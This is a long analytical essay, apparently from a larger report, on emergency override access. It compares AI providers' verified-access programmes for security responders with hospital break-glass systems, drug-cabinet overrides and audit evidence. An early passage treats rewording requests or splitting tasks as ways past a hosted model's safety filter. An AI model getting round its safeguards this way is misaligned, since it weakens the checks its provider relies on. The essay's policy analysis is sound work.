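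The traditional answer is to hire an incident response firm, and a good one brings people as well as tools. But the firm needs the right permission from the AI provider. OpenAI's ordinary Daybreak terms exclude security services that a company sells to others, and OpenAI directs firms with such work to its partner programme. The firm also needs available staff. EconoTimes' *Incident Responders Report Capacity Strain; Research Tracks AI Intrusions*, published in November, relays an NBC News report that some organisations seeking emergency help with a breach were turned away. A company with a retainer, a contract that reserves a firm's help in advance, is presumably better placed than one that starts looking for a firm after a breach.

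### The government's part in deciding who gets access

AI companies make most of these decisions themselves. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argued in June that selective access was creating a new centre of power, because the companies now help decide which defenders can use the strongest tools. A rejected security firm may have to compete against approved ones.

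Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access, the top tier, in collaboration with the US government. Anthropic doesn't describe any government role in Defense Access, so a typical responder's application shouldn't have to wait for an official.

The government can affect ordinary responders more by restricting a whole model. It imposed export controls on Fable 5 in June, and a government-led review that began on June 12 also covered Mythos 5. Anthropic later confirmed that it would redeploy Mythos 5 to selected US organisations that operate or defend critical infrastructure, according to Cyber Security News' *Anthropic Confirms Claude Mythos 5 Redeployment for US Critical Infrastructure Organizations*. A freight company might not have been selected, and a foreign one would not have been eligible. An emergency override cannot get around such restrictions, because it can open only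 a model that the provider is still allowed to offer.

### Running an open-weight model

Hugging Face's solution was to run GLM-5.2 on its own machines. Nobody has to approve this, and no provider can withdraw it mid-investigation. *The safety penalty* (Bianco, 2026), the Cisco Talos article on guardrails, urges security teams to move towards "operational sovereignty" so that their AI can keep pace with attackers who work without restrictions.

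The main obstacle is hardware. A model's weights have to fit in the memory of the chips that run it, and the largest models need several expensive chips. For example, a model with 400 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, needs 400 gigabytes for its weights. That would fill five chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each and leave no room for the logs the model needs to read. Few freight companies own a machine with that much memory. A smaller model can run on a good workstation, but it will usually make more mistakes on difficult code.

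Renting a suitable server by the hour avoids buying one and can be quick for someone who has done it before. Otherwise, choosing a model, downloading hundreds of gigabytes and getting the software to work could take up much of the time the model was meant to save.

It's harder to say how much capability a responder gives up. GLM-5.2 was good enough to decode hidden traffic and rebuild the timeline of one complicated intrusion, but that doesn't show how much faster or more accurate Mythos 5.2 would have been with relaxed safeguards. The difference probably matters little for explaining commands and decoding scripts. It could matter more when the responder needs the model to find an unknown flaw that the intruder used, since a series of wrong leads can waste a day. Open-weight models can also refuse, as Meta's sometimes did in Campbell and colleagues' test.

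Another advantage of a local model is that the evidence stays on the responder's own systems. Logs from a break-in often contain passwords, access tokens and customer data, and some of the credentials may still work. Sending the logs to a hosted model gives another company a copy. Removing the secrets first is hard because the responder has to find them, and at Hugging Face the intruder had scrambled most of them. If a hosted model had unscrambled them, the provider would have received those secrets in readable form.

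An emergency override would not solve this, and might make it slightly worse, because the provider would have to store the most sensitive material from the investigation for later review. Enterprise Frontier Safeguards would move that storage to infrastructure the customer controls, but the customer would still have to send the text to a hosted model. Some companies will accept that in an emergency, particularly if they have already revoked the credentials they know about. A local model may be the only acceptable choice for a hospital or a defense contractor, however quickly a provider lifts its filters.

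### A breach discovered on a Saturday night

Suppose the freight company discovers the intruder at 10 p.m. on Saturday, December 5, 2026. The company has an ordinary paid plan with a hosted model and has never applied for verified access. The times below for Anthropic's programme follow its published targets, and the others are rough estimates.

| Route | Earliest likely help | What it depends on |
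|---|---|---|
| Rewording the request, or using the fallback model | Saturday, within minutes | The filter letting the important parts through |
| A security product the company already uses | Saturday night | The product having a feature for this task |
| An open-weight model already installed | Saturday night | Somebody on duty who can run it |
| An outside firm with approval for client work | Saturday night or Sunday with a retainer | Free staff |
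| An open-weight model set up from scratch | Sunday to midweek | Hardware and experience |
| Anthropic's Defense Access | Monday night, or Tuesday to Wednesday if the target means working days | An account owner who applies at once and meets the security conditions |
| OpenAI's Daybreak Blue | Unknown | OpenAI's decision, for which it publishes no target |
| An outside firm that still needs Anthropic's approval | About Monday, December 14 | Two successful applications |
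| Anthropic's Red Team Access | December 19 or later | Proof of a professional testing team |

A blocked responder can start by rewording the request, which takes little effort and which OpenAI's own block message suggested in May. This may not help much, since models seem to react to the subject of a request more than to particular words. Splitting up the work would make more sense. The hosted model can help sort alerts and patch the known flaw while a person handles the parts that contain attack code.

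The company can take the most urgent steps without a model: disconnecting the affected server, resetting administrators' passwords and copying the logs. It can do all of this before anyone understands what the intruder did. But until Monday or later, it has no quick way to find out which other machines and credentials the intruder reached. If the company misses one, the intruder may use it to get back in on Sunday.

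If Hugging Face had applied for verified access on the Saturday night of its intrusion and Anthropic had met today's two-day target, the decision would have come late on Monday, several hours after the intruder's last action. Approval would have been too late to help stop the attack, but probably early enough to help with part of the analysis that followed. Many investigations last weeks, so even a company that applies after a breach should get some use out of verified access. An override would make the most difference in the first two or three days.

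A company could close most of that gap by enrolling beforehand, but few seem to have done so. In September, OpenAI counted about 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces, a tiny share of the companies an intruder might attack. A small company with no security staff has little reason to apply for a security programme before a breach, and it may not have the login controls that Anthropic requires. It's also the least likely to have a spare server or a firm on retainer when a breach comes.

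## How do hospitals give staff emergency access?

Hospitals usually build emergency override access, known as "break-glass", into the record system. A clinician who is blocked from a record sees a warning and selects a reason before opening it, and the system logs the access and alerts someone in charge. Some hospitals also keep sealed emergency accounts for times when staff can't log in, and ward drug cabinets can release some medicines before a pharmacist has reviewed the order. The hospital has nearly always already identified the staff who use these overrides, whereas an AI provider contacted by an unenrolled company outside business hours has not identified the person asking.

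### Why fixed rules aren't enough

Medical records contain private information, so hospitals restrict who can read them. *How to break access control in a controlled manner*, by Ferreira, Cruz-Correia and colleagues, describes the rules at Hospital S. João in Porto, Portugal, where more than 500 doctors used a shared electronic record every day. Doctors could read most of any patient's record, but only specially appointed doctors could read the most sensitive parts, such as HIV and cancer results.

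Suppose an ambulance brings in an unconscious patient at night, and the doctor on duty wants to give a sedative. Some HIV drugs make common sedatives much stronger, so the doctor needs to know whether the patient takes them. But this doctor isn't on the list of staff allowed to open the record, and everyone who is has gone home. Wrongly refusing access could kill the patient, while granting it needlessly would expose a private fact.

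A longer list would help only a little, because the hospital can't know in advance which doctor will meet which patient. Ferreira and colleagues make the same point about access control in general, where the usual models assume that administrators know beforehand who will need what. If the hospital dropped the restriction altogether, a doctor looking up a neighbour's test result would get no warning, and the log entry would look like everyone else's.

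Before hospitals had computers, they had an informal override. Staff could walk into the medical records room and read whatever was there, and the hospital could punish them only if somebody saw them and found it suspicious. Electronic overrides keep most of that freedom but record who uses them.

### What the law requires

The Security Rule of HIPAA, the main US federal law on the privacy of health records, requires hospitals to plan for emergency access. The current text, in eCFR's *§ 164.312 Technical safeguards*, calls for "procedures for obtaining necessary electronic protected health information during an emergency". The rule classes these procedures as "required", but encryption of stored records and automatic logoff as only "addressable", which means that an organisation may document why a measure isn't reasonable for it and use an alternative. The same section requires a unique name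 or number for every user and a means of recording and examining what users do, so emergency access must still leave a record.

The rule doesn't define an emergency or describe a warning screen. ONC's *Emergency access*, guidance from the federal office that sets certification criteria for record software, quotes the government's original reasoning, which used the example of a disaster that cuts the power. ONC interprets emergencies much more broadly, to include normal patient care in which someone needs information quickly. It also wants emergency access set up in advance for an identified group of users, with each use open to audit. ONC lets hospitals decide who belongs in the group and what counts as an emergency, subject to other laws and the standard of care.

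Portuguese law restricts genetic information to a limited group of health professionals. Ferreira, Chadwick and colleagues (2009) report in *How to securely break into RBAC* that staff at a Portuguese healthcare institution, advised by its ethics committee, asked for a break-glass function so that they could comply with the law while allowing controlled exceptions. *A Case Study of Break the Glass in Healthcare* describes the resulting system, which warns professionals outside the group that they aren't authorised but lets them proceed in an emergency and justify themselves later. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation also permits the use of health data to protect someone's life when the patient can't consent, though it doesn't prescribe a mechanism.

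### From warning to review

The Porto design shows how the procedure works for a doctor who has already signed in. Other hospitals vary the details, and many add a password check.

1. **Warning.** The doctor searches for a patient, and the system finds that the doctor lacks permission. It shows a message explaining that they can still open the record, but that it will log everything they do.
2. **Reason.** The screen freezes until the doctor either withdraws or agrees and picks a reason.
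3. **Password.** Many systems ask for the doctor's password again. This stops a passer-by from using a computer that a colleague has left unlocked, and makes it harder for the doctor to blame somebody else later.
4. **Access for a limited time.** The record opens. After a set period the restriction returns, and the doctor has to repeat the procedure to continue.
5. **Alert.** The system notifies someone responsible. In Porto this was the doctor's superior. In many American hospitals it is a privacy officer, the employee in charge of keeping records confidential.
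6. **Review.** That person looks at the log and decides whether the access was justified.

Nobody checks the stated reason before the record opens, so a snooping doctor can pick "emergency" as easily as an honest one. But a reviewer can later compare the reason with the patient's movements and treatment, and a doctor who lied has left a false statement under their own name.

The warning alone deters some doctors. In trials at the Porto hospital, nearly half of the doctors who could have broken the glass chose not to, Chadwick (2009) reported to an access-control standards group in *Break the Glass policies*. Some may only have been curious about the record, but others may have needed it and feared trouble, so the figure doesn't show whether the warning was the right strength.

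The warning can also reveal private information. A doctor who sees that a patient has a restricted HIV result has learned a lot before agreeing to anything. A vaguer message saying that some information is missing protects the patient better. But with no message at all, doctors wouldn't know when to break the glass, and careful doctors might start doing it for every patient.

The time limit on an override is another compromise, because a short one interrupts treatment and a long one leaves the record open after the need has passed. Hospitals also have to decide whether one override opens a single document or the patient's whole record. Opening the whole record exposes more information, but it gives the doctor one warning and the reviewer one event to judge, instead of a dozen of each.

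Ferreira and colleagues expected the organisational parts to be harder than the software. The system has to know who a doctor's superior is to alert them, and hospital staff often change roles and departments. They also worried that managers would get too many notifications and stop reading them, and they left open who should be able to break the glass and how the hospital should discipline misuse. When they wrote, the hospital had not fully implemented the policy and the tools for managing notifications were unfinished, so their paper is better evidence about the design than about how it performed.

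### When nobody can log in

All of this assumes that the doctor can sign in. If the login server is down, or a nurse helping out from another hospital has no account, they can't reach the warning screen. *Break-Glass* (2004), a white paper by the Joint NEMA/COCIR/JIRA Security and Privacy Committee, a group of medical equipment trade associations, uses the term for giving operators access to scanners and information systems when normal authentication fails or they can't complete it.

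The usual solution is an account that the hospital creates in advance and locks away. Brucker and Petritsch (2009), in *Extending Access Control Models with Break-glass*, describe four steps. Administrators first create the accounts, which gives them time to consider what each should be able to do and how to log its use. They then put the login details within quick reach of staff, on a printed page, a magnetic-stripe card, a smart card or a token, sometimes inside a real glass cabinet. They monitor the accounts, and the system can alert a security administrator as soon as someone activates one. Finally, they clean up after each use. OpenEMR, an open-source record system, has stricter instructions for this last step. Its *Emergency Access Procedure* tells administrators to log all emergency activity whatever the normal logging level, and afterwards to delete the account and audit what happened.

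| | Override by a signed-in user | Sealed emergency account |
|---|---|---|
| Problem it solves | The rules deny access | The user can't log in |
| Name in the log | The user's own | The account's |
| How access ends | The restriction returns after a set time | Staff disable or delete the account |
| Main weakness | People may click through the warning | Whoever finds the card can use it |

If a log entry shows only "emergency account 2", the reviewer needs a sign-out sheet or a camera to find out who held the card. A shared account also fits poorly with HIPAA's requirement that every user have a unique identity. A hospital is probably better off reserving sealed accounts for failed logins and using the signed-in override for everything else.

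Specialists disagree about what to call these emergency overrides. In *Draft BTG Profile*, Davis, a security architect at the US Department of Veterans Affairs, reserved "break-glass" for people who already have the right to see a record. A clinician who opens a celebrity's file, for example, gets a warning and extra auditing but no new permissions. Davis compared this to a school fire alarm, which any pupil may pull without asking a teacher but will get in trouble for pulling falsely. The glass panel "forces the user to stop and think before acting", according to the health data standard that Davis quoted. Davis used "emergency access" for a separate procedure that gives people rights they normally lack. The Porto doctor opening an HIV result would be an example of emergency access. The screens may look identical in both cases, but a hospital that grants extra rights has to decide in advance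 who can get them and how far they extend.

### Optimistic security

Computer scientists have a general theory of this kind of access. Dean Povey named it in a 1999 workshop paper, *Optimistic Security*, and developed it in a companion paper on the Unix operating system, *Enforcing Well-formed and Partially-formed Transactions for Unix* (1999). There he argues that security systems account for the risk of granting access but rarely for the risk of denying it.

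Povey sorts users' actions into three groups. The rules explicitly allow legitimate actions and explicitly forbid dangerous ones. Questionable actions fall in between, since they need privileges that the user doesn't normally have, but the user may have a good reason to take them. In Povey's example, an employee comes in early to print a proposal before a deadline and finds that somebody has changed the printer's configuration. The employee normally shouldn't edit the configuration file, but doing so is sensible this time because the administrator isn't there.

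An ordinary system is pessimistic and blocks everything an administrator hasn't approved. An optimistic system blocks only dangerous actions. It allows and logs questionable ones, and an administrator repairs any damage later. Povey says this works if users are generally trustworthy and rarely need questionable actions, and if the administrator can undo the harm. To meet the last condition, Povey would let users run only operations that come with a second operation to reverse them. The system would write both to a log that users can add to but not alter. Povey built a prototype that could restore changed files.

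Povey thought this approach suited health care, where work is urgent and shared, better than accounting, where the risk of fraud is too high. I think that's right for changing records, because staff can correct a wrong entry, but it's much less convincing for reading them. Povey's rules protect the correctness of data, and no reversing operation can make a doctor forget an HIV result. A hospital that lets people read restricted records optimistically therefore can't meet the third of Povey's conditions and depends heavily on the other two.

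Ferreira and colleagues rely on accountability. They want "maximum freedom", so that users can always get the information they need, and "maximum responsibility", so that users know they are breaking a rule and the hospital can prove they did it. Accountability can't restore a patient's privacy, so it has to deter people, and how well it does that depends on whether anybody reads the logs.

### A rule with three outcomes

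Most hospital software assigns permissions by role, such as doctor or nurse, an approach called role-based access control (RBAC). An ordinary RBAC system can either grant or deny a request for a record. In a 2009 paper, Ferreira and colleagues added a third response, in which the user has no access yet but will get it if they choose to "break the glass". They called the extended model BTG-RBAC.

Breaking the glass triggers obligations, which are actions the system must carry out when it grants access. Chadwick, who helped develop the model, gives three examples: writing to an audit log, emailing the user's manager, and restoring the glass after 30 minutes. The hospital can choose others.

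Ferreira and Lenzini (2016), in *Comparing and Integrating Break-the-Glass and Delegation*, give a compact version of the rule. Let *p* be a permission, such as reading a certain blood test, and let BTG(*p*) be the permission to break the glass on it. Let π be the hospital's list of who holds which permissions. With the obligations written in, the answer to a user *u* who asks for *p* is:

- **permit**, if (*u*, *p*) is in π;
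- **permit with obligations**, if (*u*, *p*) is not in π, but (*u*, BTG(*p*)) is, and *u* agrees to break the glass;
- **deny**, in every other case.

In the paper's example, a patient, Rachel, has tested positive for HIV while her doctor, John, is travelling. John has permission to read the test. Mario, a colleague who sometimes stands in for John, has permission only to break the glass on it, so he can read the result only if he accepts the obligations. A doctor who isn't on the list can't read it even by accepting them. So in this model, somebody must grant permission to override in advance.

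Ferreira and Lenzini also point out a flaw in the 2009 model. Once one user breaks the glass, other people with the same role can open the record without taking on any obligations until the system restores the glass. They think this invites abuse, so their version requires every user to break the glass personally.

Another weakness of their example, which they acknowledge, is that Mario can break the glass all year, even when John is at work. For a planned absence, it would be better for John to delegate the permission to Mario when he leaves and take it back when he returns. John could also combine the two methods by letting an assistant break the glass to transfer the permission to Mario. In an emergency, the assistant could then get Rachel seen without being able to read her test.

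Brucker and Petritsch go further and allow several levels of emergency, each with its own obligations. Their system tries the normal rules first, then the active emergency levels, starting with the least permissive. It stops at the first that allows the request and applies that level's obligations. A hospital might let any doctor read a medication list at a low level with only a log entry, and require an immediate alert for psychiatric notes at a higher one. The hospital can also keep the highest level switched off until there is a disaster, with a separate rule about who may switch it on. This seems a clear improvement on a single break-glass override, because a doctor who needs a little extra access doesn't need to unlock everything. But the hospital has more rules to write and keep up to date, and Brucker and Petritsch observe that seldom-used procedures get little testing.

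### Overrides on drug cabinets

Hospitals have a second kind of emergency override, on the automated dispensing cabinets that store medicines on the wards. Normally a doctor orders a drug, a pharmacist reviews the order for problems such as allergies and wrong doses, and the cabinet then lets a nurse take the drug. The override lets the nurse take it before the review. This makes sense when a patient has stopped breathing after an opioid overdose and can't wait for a pharmacist to review the order for the antidote.

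The main danger is honest error. The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory describes a patient who received two doses of an antibiotic before the pharmacy reviewed the order and noticed a recorded penicillin allergy. In another case, a pharmacist noticed a patient's recorded morphine allergy, but was still trying to intervene when a nurse used the override to take out morphine and gave it to the patient. Neither patient suffered serious harm.

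*Limit Use of ADC Overrides to Keep Patients Safe* (Taylor, 2023) describes a 2017 case in which the American nurse RaDonda Vaught wanted the sedative Versed for a 75-year-old patient and typed "VE" into a drug cabinet in override mode. Vaught took out vecuronium, which paralyses the muscles, and the patient died. A court convicted Vaught of two felonies and imposed three years of probation. Reviewing the cabinet's log could explain the error only after the harm was done.

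Safety bodies therefore try to limit what the override can release. ISMP (2024), the Institute for Safe Medication Practices, recommends four controls to hospitals:

- Keep the list of available drugs short: antidotes, rescue and reversal drugs, life-sustaining drugs, and some treatments for acute pain or severe nausea.
- Require an order before anyone removes a drug, even if the order is only spoken.
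- Check overrides afterwards, to see whether each was appropriate and whether staff recorded the order and the dose.
- Review the list itself from time to time.

Because an order is still required, an override skips only the pharmacist's review. A prescriber has still decided that the patient needs the drug, or a standing protocol calls for it. ISMP adds that a drug's presence on the list isn't enough to justify an override, because the situation must also be too urgent to wait. It advises hospitals to stock these drugs in few strengths and small quantities, which limits the harm from one bad removal, and to watch for staff who take more than one dose.

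ISMP also found that nurses and other practitioners often come to see the override as routine, and that the later review is often missing or inadequate. Better software can prevent some mistakes. Since 2019, ISMP has recommended that cabinets require at least the first five letters of a drug's name, which would distinguish Versed from vecuronium. It more recently called this an interim measure and asked manufacturers for smarter search functions.

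Hospitals can also reduce the need for an override by making the normal check available at all hours. *Safe Medication Practices* (2007), from ISMP's Canadian counterpart, advised hospitals to restrict or eliminate one such override except when the computer system is down. For evenings and nights, it suggested that pharmacists review orders from another site, possibly through a service shared by several hospitals. A hospital pays for this cover every night, even when there are few orders, while an override adds almost no expense unless someone takes out the wrong drug.

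## How often is hospital emergency access used and abused?

Staff use an emergency override about once in every thousand times they open a record in some systems, and routinely in others. The difference seems to depend largely on how often normal restrictions block their work. Abuse is much harder to measure. Dutch and American hospitals have caught hundreds of employees opening records they had no reason to see, but many of those employees may not have needed an override to do so. Hospitals have also reviewed too little emergency access for the cases they find to show how common abuse is.

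### Norway, where the override became routine

In the classic study, *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems* (2006), Rostad and Edsberg analysed access logs from a Norwegian hospital record system that relied heavily on overrides. They concluded that staff used the override too often, and too widely across the hospital, for it to be called an exception.

*Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice*, a later review of methods for spotting suspicious behaviour by health staff, gives figures from a Norwegian study that is probably the same one. Staff opened about 50% of 100,000 patient records by "self-authorisation", another name for breaking the glass. The review attributes this to 12,298 staff, "representing approximately 45% of the users". Nearly half of the users had therefore broken the glass, but 12,298 could be either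 the number who did so or the total number with access to the system, of whom about 5,500 did so.

These percentages count records and users, which makes overrides look more common than a count of accesses would. Suppose 40 employees open a patient's record during a hospital stay and one of them uses the override. That record counts as opened by override, but only 2.5% of the accesses to it were overrides. The Norwegian figures therefore don't mean that half of all accesses were emergencies.

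They also don't show how many of the overrides were improper. Rostad and Edsberg judged it infeasible to check the log for misuse because it was huge and the reasons in it were mostly uninformative or chosen from a preset list. If thousands of entries give the same stock reason, a reviewer has to investigate each one to tell whether the person had a legitimate need or was just curious.

When staff did write an informative reason, it often pointed to a need that the hospital could have met with ordinary permissions. Rostad and Edsberg therefore saw the log mainly as a way to find out which rules were wrong, and thought more detailed logging would help with this. Similarly, if classifiers kept blocking routine investigations, responders would open an AI model's emergency mode every day, and honest use would fill the log.

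*Elektronisk pasientjournal og taushetsplikt*, by Norway's health inspectorate (Helsetilsynet), describes weak controls found during visits to two large hospital trusts in 2006. The systems did not adequately protect patients' records from employees with no legitimate need to see them. This was partly because the software couldn't restrict access as the law required, and partly because the trusts hadn't used some of the restrictions available. Monitoring was so poor that employees who snooped in clinical departments were unlikely to be caught.

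### Australia, where most overrides had nothing to override

Australia's My Health Record is a national system that collects summaries of people's health information for the professionals who treat them. Patients can use a code to restrict access to their whole record or to single documents, and a clinician can override the restriction in an emergency. The system was voluntary until 2019, when it began to include everyone who didn't opt out. The Australian National Audit Office (ANAO) examined it that year.

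According to *Third party minimum cyber compliance for My Health Record skipped* (2019), a news report on the audit, clinicians used the override 205 times in March 2019, in 0.1% of record accesses. That implies roughly 200,000 accesses in the month. Patients had put an access code on only about 0.1% of records, so clinicians rarely had anything to override. In Norway, by contrast, staff needed the override for much of their daily work.

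Clinicians pressed the emergency button anyway. Only 8.2% of the emergency accesses were to records with access controls. The rest were to records that the patient had not restricted, so the override achieved nothing. (No whole number of cases out of 205 rounds to 8.2%, so this percentage probably covers more than the one month.)

PortSwigger's *Audit finds centralized database puts patient privacy at risk* described this as widespread misuse. That is fair if misuse means using a function for something other than its purpose, but this use isn't evidence of widespread snooping. A snooper gains nothing by declaring an emergency to open an unrestricted record, and doing so leaves a conspicuous log entry. More likely, clinicians treating urgent cases pressed the button because it was marked for emergencies.

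Still, 8.2% of overrides were on restricted records, about 80 times the share expected if clinicians had used the override at random (about one in a thousand). Some clinicians evidently met a restriction and overrode it. The 8.2% doesn't show whether they had good reason to, and these are the cases in which an override could have exposed something the patient wanted to hide.

Government News reports that some of the emergency accesses indicated "a potential contravention" of the law. At the time of the audit, neither the agency running the system nor the healthcare providers had notified the privacy regulator of any of them. Emergency accesses had risen from 80 a month in July 2018, but many more people had records by March, so clinicians may not have become more willing to use the override.

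The privacy regulator, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), tells clinicians in its guidance, *My Health Record emergency access function*, to expect to need the override rarely, and warns that unauthorised use can bring civil or criminal penalties. The OAIC separately surveyed healthcare providers about the function. In its *My Health Record Emergency Access Summary Assessment Report*, 14 respondents, or 5%, gave no reason for using the override that the law would accept. This figure measures how well providers understood the rules. It isn't an abuse rate, because respondents described their own reasons, and someone who had looked up a former spouse would be unlikely to mention it.

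### A celebrity's file in The Hague

In January 2018, the HagaZiekenhuis, a hospital in The Hague, treated a Dutch reality television star. The Dutch data protection regulator's penalty decision, *Besluit tot het opleggen van een bestuurlijke boete* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2019), records that 197 employees opened the patient's file. The hospital first found that 100 of them had done so improperly, then corrected the number to 85. It counted access as improper if the employee was not directly involved in the patient's treatment or the related administration.

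So 43% of the people who opened this file should not have done so. That figure is not a reliable guide to other patients' files, since this patient was famous and the hospital investigated because unusually many people had opened the file.

The regulator fined the hospital €460,000 in June 2019 for poor security of patient files, according to DutchNews.nl's *Hospital fined €460,000 for privacy breaches after Barbie case* (2019). It imposed the fine because the hospital still let staff log in with only a username and password and still did not regularly review its access logs. A court reduced the fine to €350,000 in 2021, according to Enforcement Tracker.

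For an emergency override, whether the 85 employees broke the glass or simply opened the file matters more than their curiosity, and the evidence is mixed. Computable quotes the hospital's explanation that the system routinely asks employees who aren't treating the patient what their relationship to the patient is, so that they make a conscious choice. If the question appeared every time, all 85 answered it and opened the file.

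But probably only some of the 85 clicked through the warning screen while others never saw it, in unknown proportions. According to the regulator's investigation report, *Toegang tot digitale patiëntdossiers door medewerkers van het HagaZiekenhuis* (2019), the warning appeared when an employee looked up a patient who wasn't on their department's appointment, work or bed list, or opened a specialty's file without the rights to it. A nurse on the patient's own ward who had no part in the treatment could presumably have opened the file without a warning. The hospital also discovered in April 2018 that it had set many employees' permissions too broadly, which would have let more people in without the warning.

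### Four years of snooping, mostly without an override

The route of access is clearer in a case at the Bravis hospital, also in the Netherlands. *Ziekenhuis aansprakelijk voor schade door onrechtmatige inzage medewerkster in patiëntendossier* (Oostveen and Rijsenbrij, 2023) annotates the September 2022 court judgment. A hospital secretary was living with a patient's former partner, who wrote a book about the divorce that included medical details. The secretary published the book, and the patient then asked the hospital for the access log of her file.

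The log showed that the secretary opened the file on 79 occasions between June 2014 and June 2018. She used the emergency procedure six times. If those were six separate occasions, she used ordinary permissions on more than nine in ten of the 79. The hospital also found that she had used colleagues' access rights to read the file, so the true number may be higher. She also opened the files of the patient's mother and daughter.

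She rarely needed the override because, until October 2017, she worked as a secretary in the emergency department, where she could open any patient's file without a warning. The hospital argued that the emergency procedure was too cumbersome for a department where every second can count, and the court accepted that this broad access was justified. From July 2016 she also worked as a planner in intensive care. In that role she had narrower permissions and had to use the emergency procedure to see this patient's file.

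If the hospital had measured only abuse of its emergency procedure, it would have counted six events and missed most of the snooping. The secretary could still have read the file without that procedure, using the access she had through her emergency department job. An emergency override adds some opportunities for abuse, but a snooper may hardly need it when ordinary permissions are broad.

An American count also covers all kinds of unauthorised access. *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees' Unauthorized Access* reports that a large academic medical centre's monitoring system flagged 444 employees between January and July 2018, or about two a day. None of them belonged to the patient's care team or had permission to open the record. Calculating a rate would require the number of employees or accesses that the system monitored.

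### How much goes unreviewed

CBP (2013), a report by the Dutch regulator's predecessor, warned about weak review long before these cases. It studied whether care institutions limited access to patient files and checked their logs. None of the institutions it examined checked all access systematically. At most they checked uses of the emergency button, and usually only a sample of those or the ones that had drawn complaints.

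The HagaZiekenhuis's policy called for regular checks of emergency access, but the regulator found none by June 2019. For other files, the hospital planned to check one at random every two months. If each of its roughly 28,500 admissions a year was a different patient, an admitted patient's file would have had about a 1 in 4,750 chance of being selected in a given year. Between January and October 2018, the hospital checked only six files apart from the celebrity's, all at the request of patients or employees.

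Those six checks found nothing wrong, but that is only weak evidence that improper access is rare. Even if a third of all files contained an improper access, six files picked at random would all be clean about 9% of the time.

The hospital said it checked so few files because each one took so long. Somebody had to go through the log line by line and work out whether each person listed had belonged to the patient's treatment team. The hospital estimated that the first three steps took about eight hours, a third to a half of the whole job. A full check of one patient's file would therefore take 16 to 24 hours.

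At Bravis, the data protection officer did the checking without instructions from management. Every month the officer picked one day at random, scanned that day's list for suspicious entries, such as a patient and an employee with the same name, and checked the log of two files. The officer never checked access by staff with unlimited permissions, so the checks left out everything the secretary did in her emergency department role.

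Her six uses of the emergency procedure were on the list but were unlikely to attract attention. If they fell on six different days, the chance that the officer picked at least one of those days was about 18%. Even then, the officer would have had to notice the entry or happen to choose that patient's file. The court held that the checks were far too small and not systematic, and that the hospital was liable.

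Other hospitals had similar lapses. The EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines OLVG hospital for inadequate protection of medical records* describes one that automatically logged who opened which file but didn't review the logs often enough. In a parliamentary answer about Bravis, *Vragen van het lid Veldman (VVD) aan de Minister voor Medische Zorg* (2021), the Dutch health minister said that all Dutch hospitals would have their access security audited that year. In the Australian survey, fewer than 13% of respondents reviewed their access logs, although most knew that they had to report misuse.

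### Drug cabinets

Drug cabinet overrides can cause serious harm without any abuse. In 2017, RaDonda Vaught used one at Vanderbilt University Medical Center and fatally mixed up two drugs. A reviewer looking only for dishonest staff would have had no reason to count that override, so hospitals need to count wrong drugs and wrong doses separately from theft.

Theft is hard to recognise in a cabinet's log. A nurse who steals an opioid can take it out under the name of a patient who plausibly needs it, and the entry looks normal until somebody compares it with the doctor's order and the record of doses given. If the dose is missing from that record, the nurse may have stolen it, or may have given it and forgotten to write it down.

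The share of drugs that nurses take out by override is also a poor measure of safety on its own. Night-time pharmacist cover and a shorter list of available drugs could each lower it by the same amount, but the shorter list may make some patients wait longer for treatment. As in Norway, a high rate may mean that the normal procedure is too slow for ordinary work. ISMP's observation that nurses come to treat the override as routine fits that explanation.

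### What the counts can support

The number of cases a hospital detects is a minimum for the true number, and it depends heavily on how hard the hospital looks. Suppose three hospitals each have 200 snooping overrides a year, and their reviewers check overrides at random and recognise half of the improper ones they see.

| | Few overrides, more review | Few overrides, little review | Routine overrides |
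|---|---|---|---|
| Overrides a year | 10,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Snooping overrides | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| True share of snooping | 2% | 2% | 0.2% |
| Overrides checked | 500 | 100 | 500 |
| Cases found in an average year | 5 | 1 | 0.5 |

All three hospitals would report very little abuse. The hospital that finds one case would look five times safer than the one that finds five, but only because it checked a fifth as many overrides. At the hospital where overrides are routine, reviewers would find one case every two years, because nearly all the overrides they check are honest. That hospital could also report that only 0.2% of its overrides are improper, even though its patients are snooped on just as much as patients at the other two.

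If a hospital gave everyone unlimited permissions, its figures would improve further because it would have no overrides and so no override abuse. People like the Bravis secretary would keep reading files through their ordinary access.

The measured figures also count different things:

| Setting | Period | What the figure counts | Result | What counted as improper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norwegian hospital records | 2006 or earlier | Patient records that staff opened by override | About 50% of 100,000 | No measure |
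| My Health Record, Australia | March 2019 | Overrides as a share of record accesses | 205, or 0.1% | No measure |
| My Health Record, Australia | Probably longer than one month | Overrides on records without access controls | 91.8% of overrides | Nothing to override |
| HagaZiekenhuis | 2018 | Employees who opened one celebrity's file | 85 of 197 improper | No part in treatment or administration |
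| Bravis | June 2014 to June 2018 | Times one secretary opened one patient's file | 79, with six uses of the emergency procedure | No part in treatment or administration |
| American academic medical centre | January to July 2018 | Employees flagged for unauthorised access | 444, total unknown | Outside the care team and without permission |

Reported use of emergency access ranges widely, from one access in a thousand to a system where staff had used overrides to open about half of patients' records. These figures aren't directly comparable because the first is a share of accesses and the second is a share of patients. The evidence is too weak to estimate what share of overrides are abuse. All the figures for improper access come from cases involving a famous patient, a single offender or a count of all unauthorised access, and none comes from a properly investigated random sample of overrides.

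An AI provider therefore can't use hospital data to predict its own abuse rate. Even a good hospital figure would describe known employees who could lose their jobs, while an emergency mode might be open to strangers. The Norwegian experience is easier to apply. Before building an emergency mode, a provider can estimate how often responders would use it by counting how often its classifiers block legitimate investigations.

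## Does checking after the fact catch and deter misuse?

Later checks can deter hospital staff who believe they will be noticed. In a trial at an American hospital, a single e-mail to staff caught snooping in patient records cut the share who did it again from 40% to 2%. Detecting snooping is harder. A large hospital logs far more record accesses in a day than its privacy staff could investigate, and when snooping is rare, most of the accesses that software flags as suspicious are false alarms.

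### How hospitals choose what to review

Every check starts from the audit log, which lists who opened a record, when, and what they did. The US certification rule for health record software, *§170.315(d)(10) Auditing actions on health information*, bars the software from changing or deleting log entries and requires it to detect tampering. HIPAA also requires hospitals to review their logs regularly, but the wording quoted in Bluesight's *Illuminating a Black Box in Healthcare* sets no minimum number of checks.

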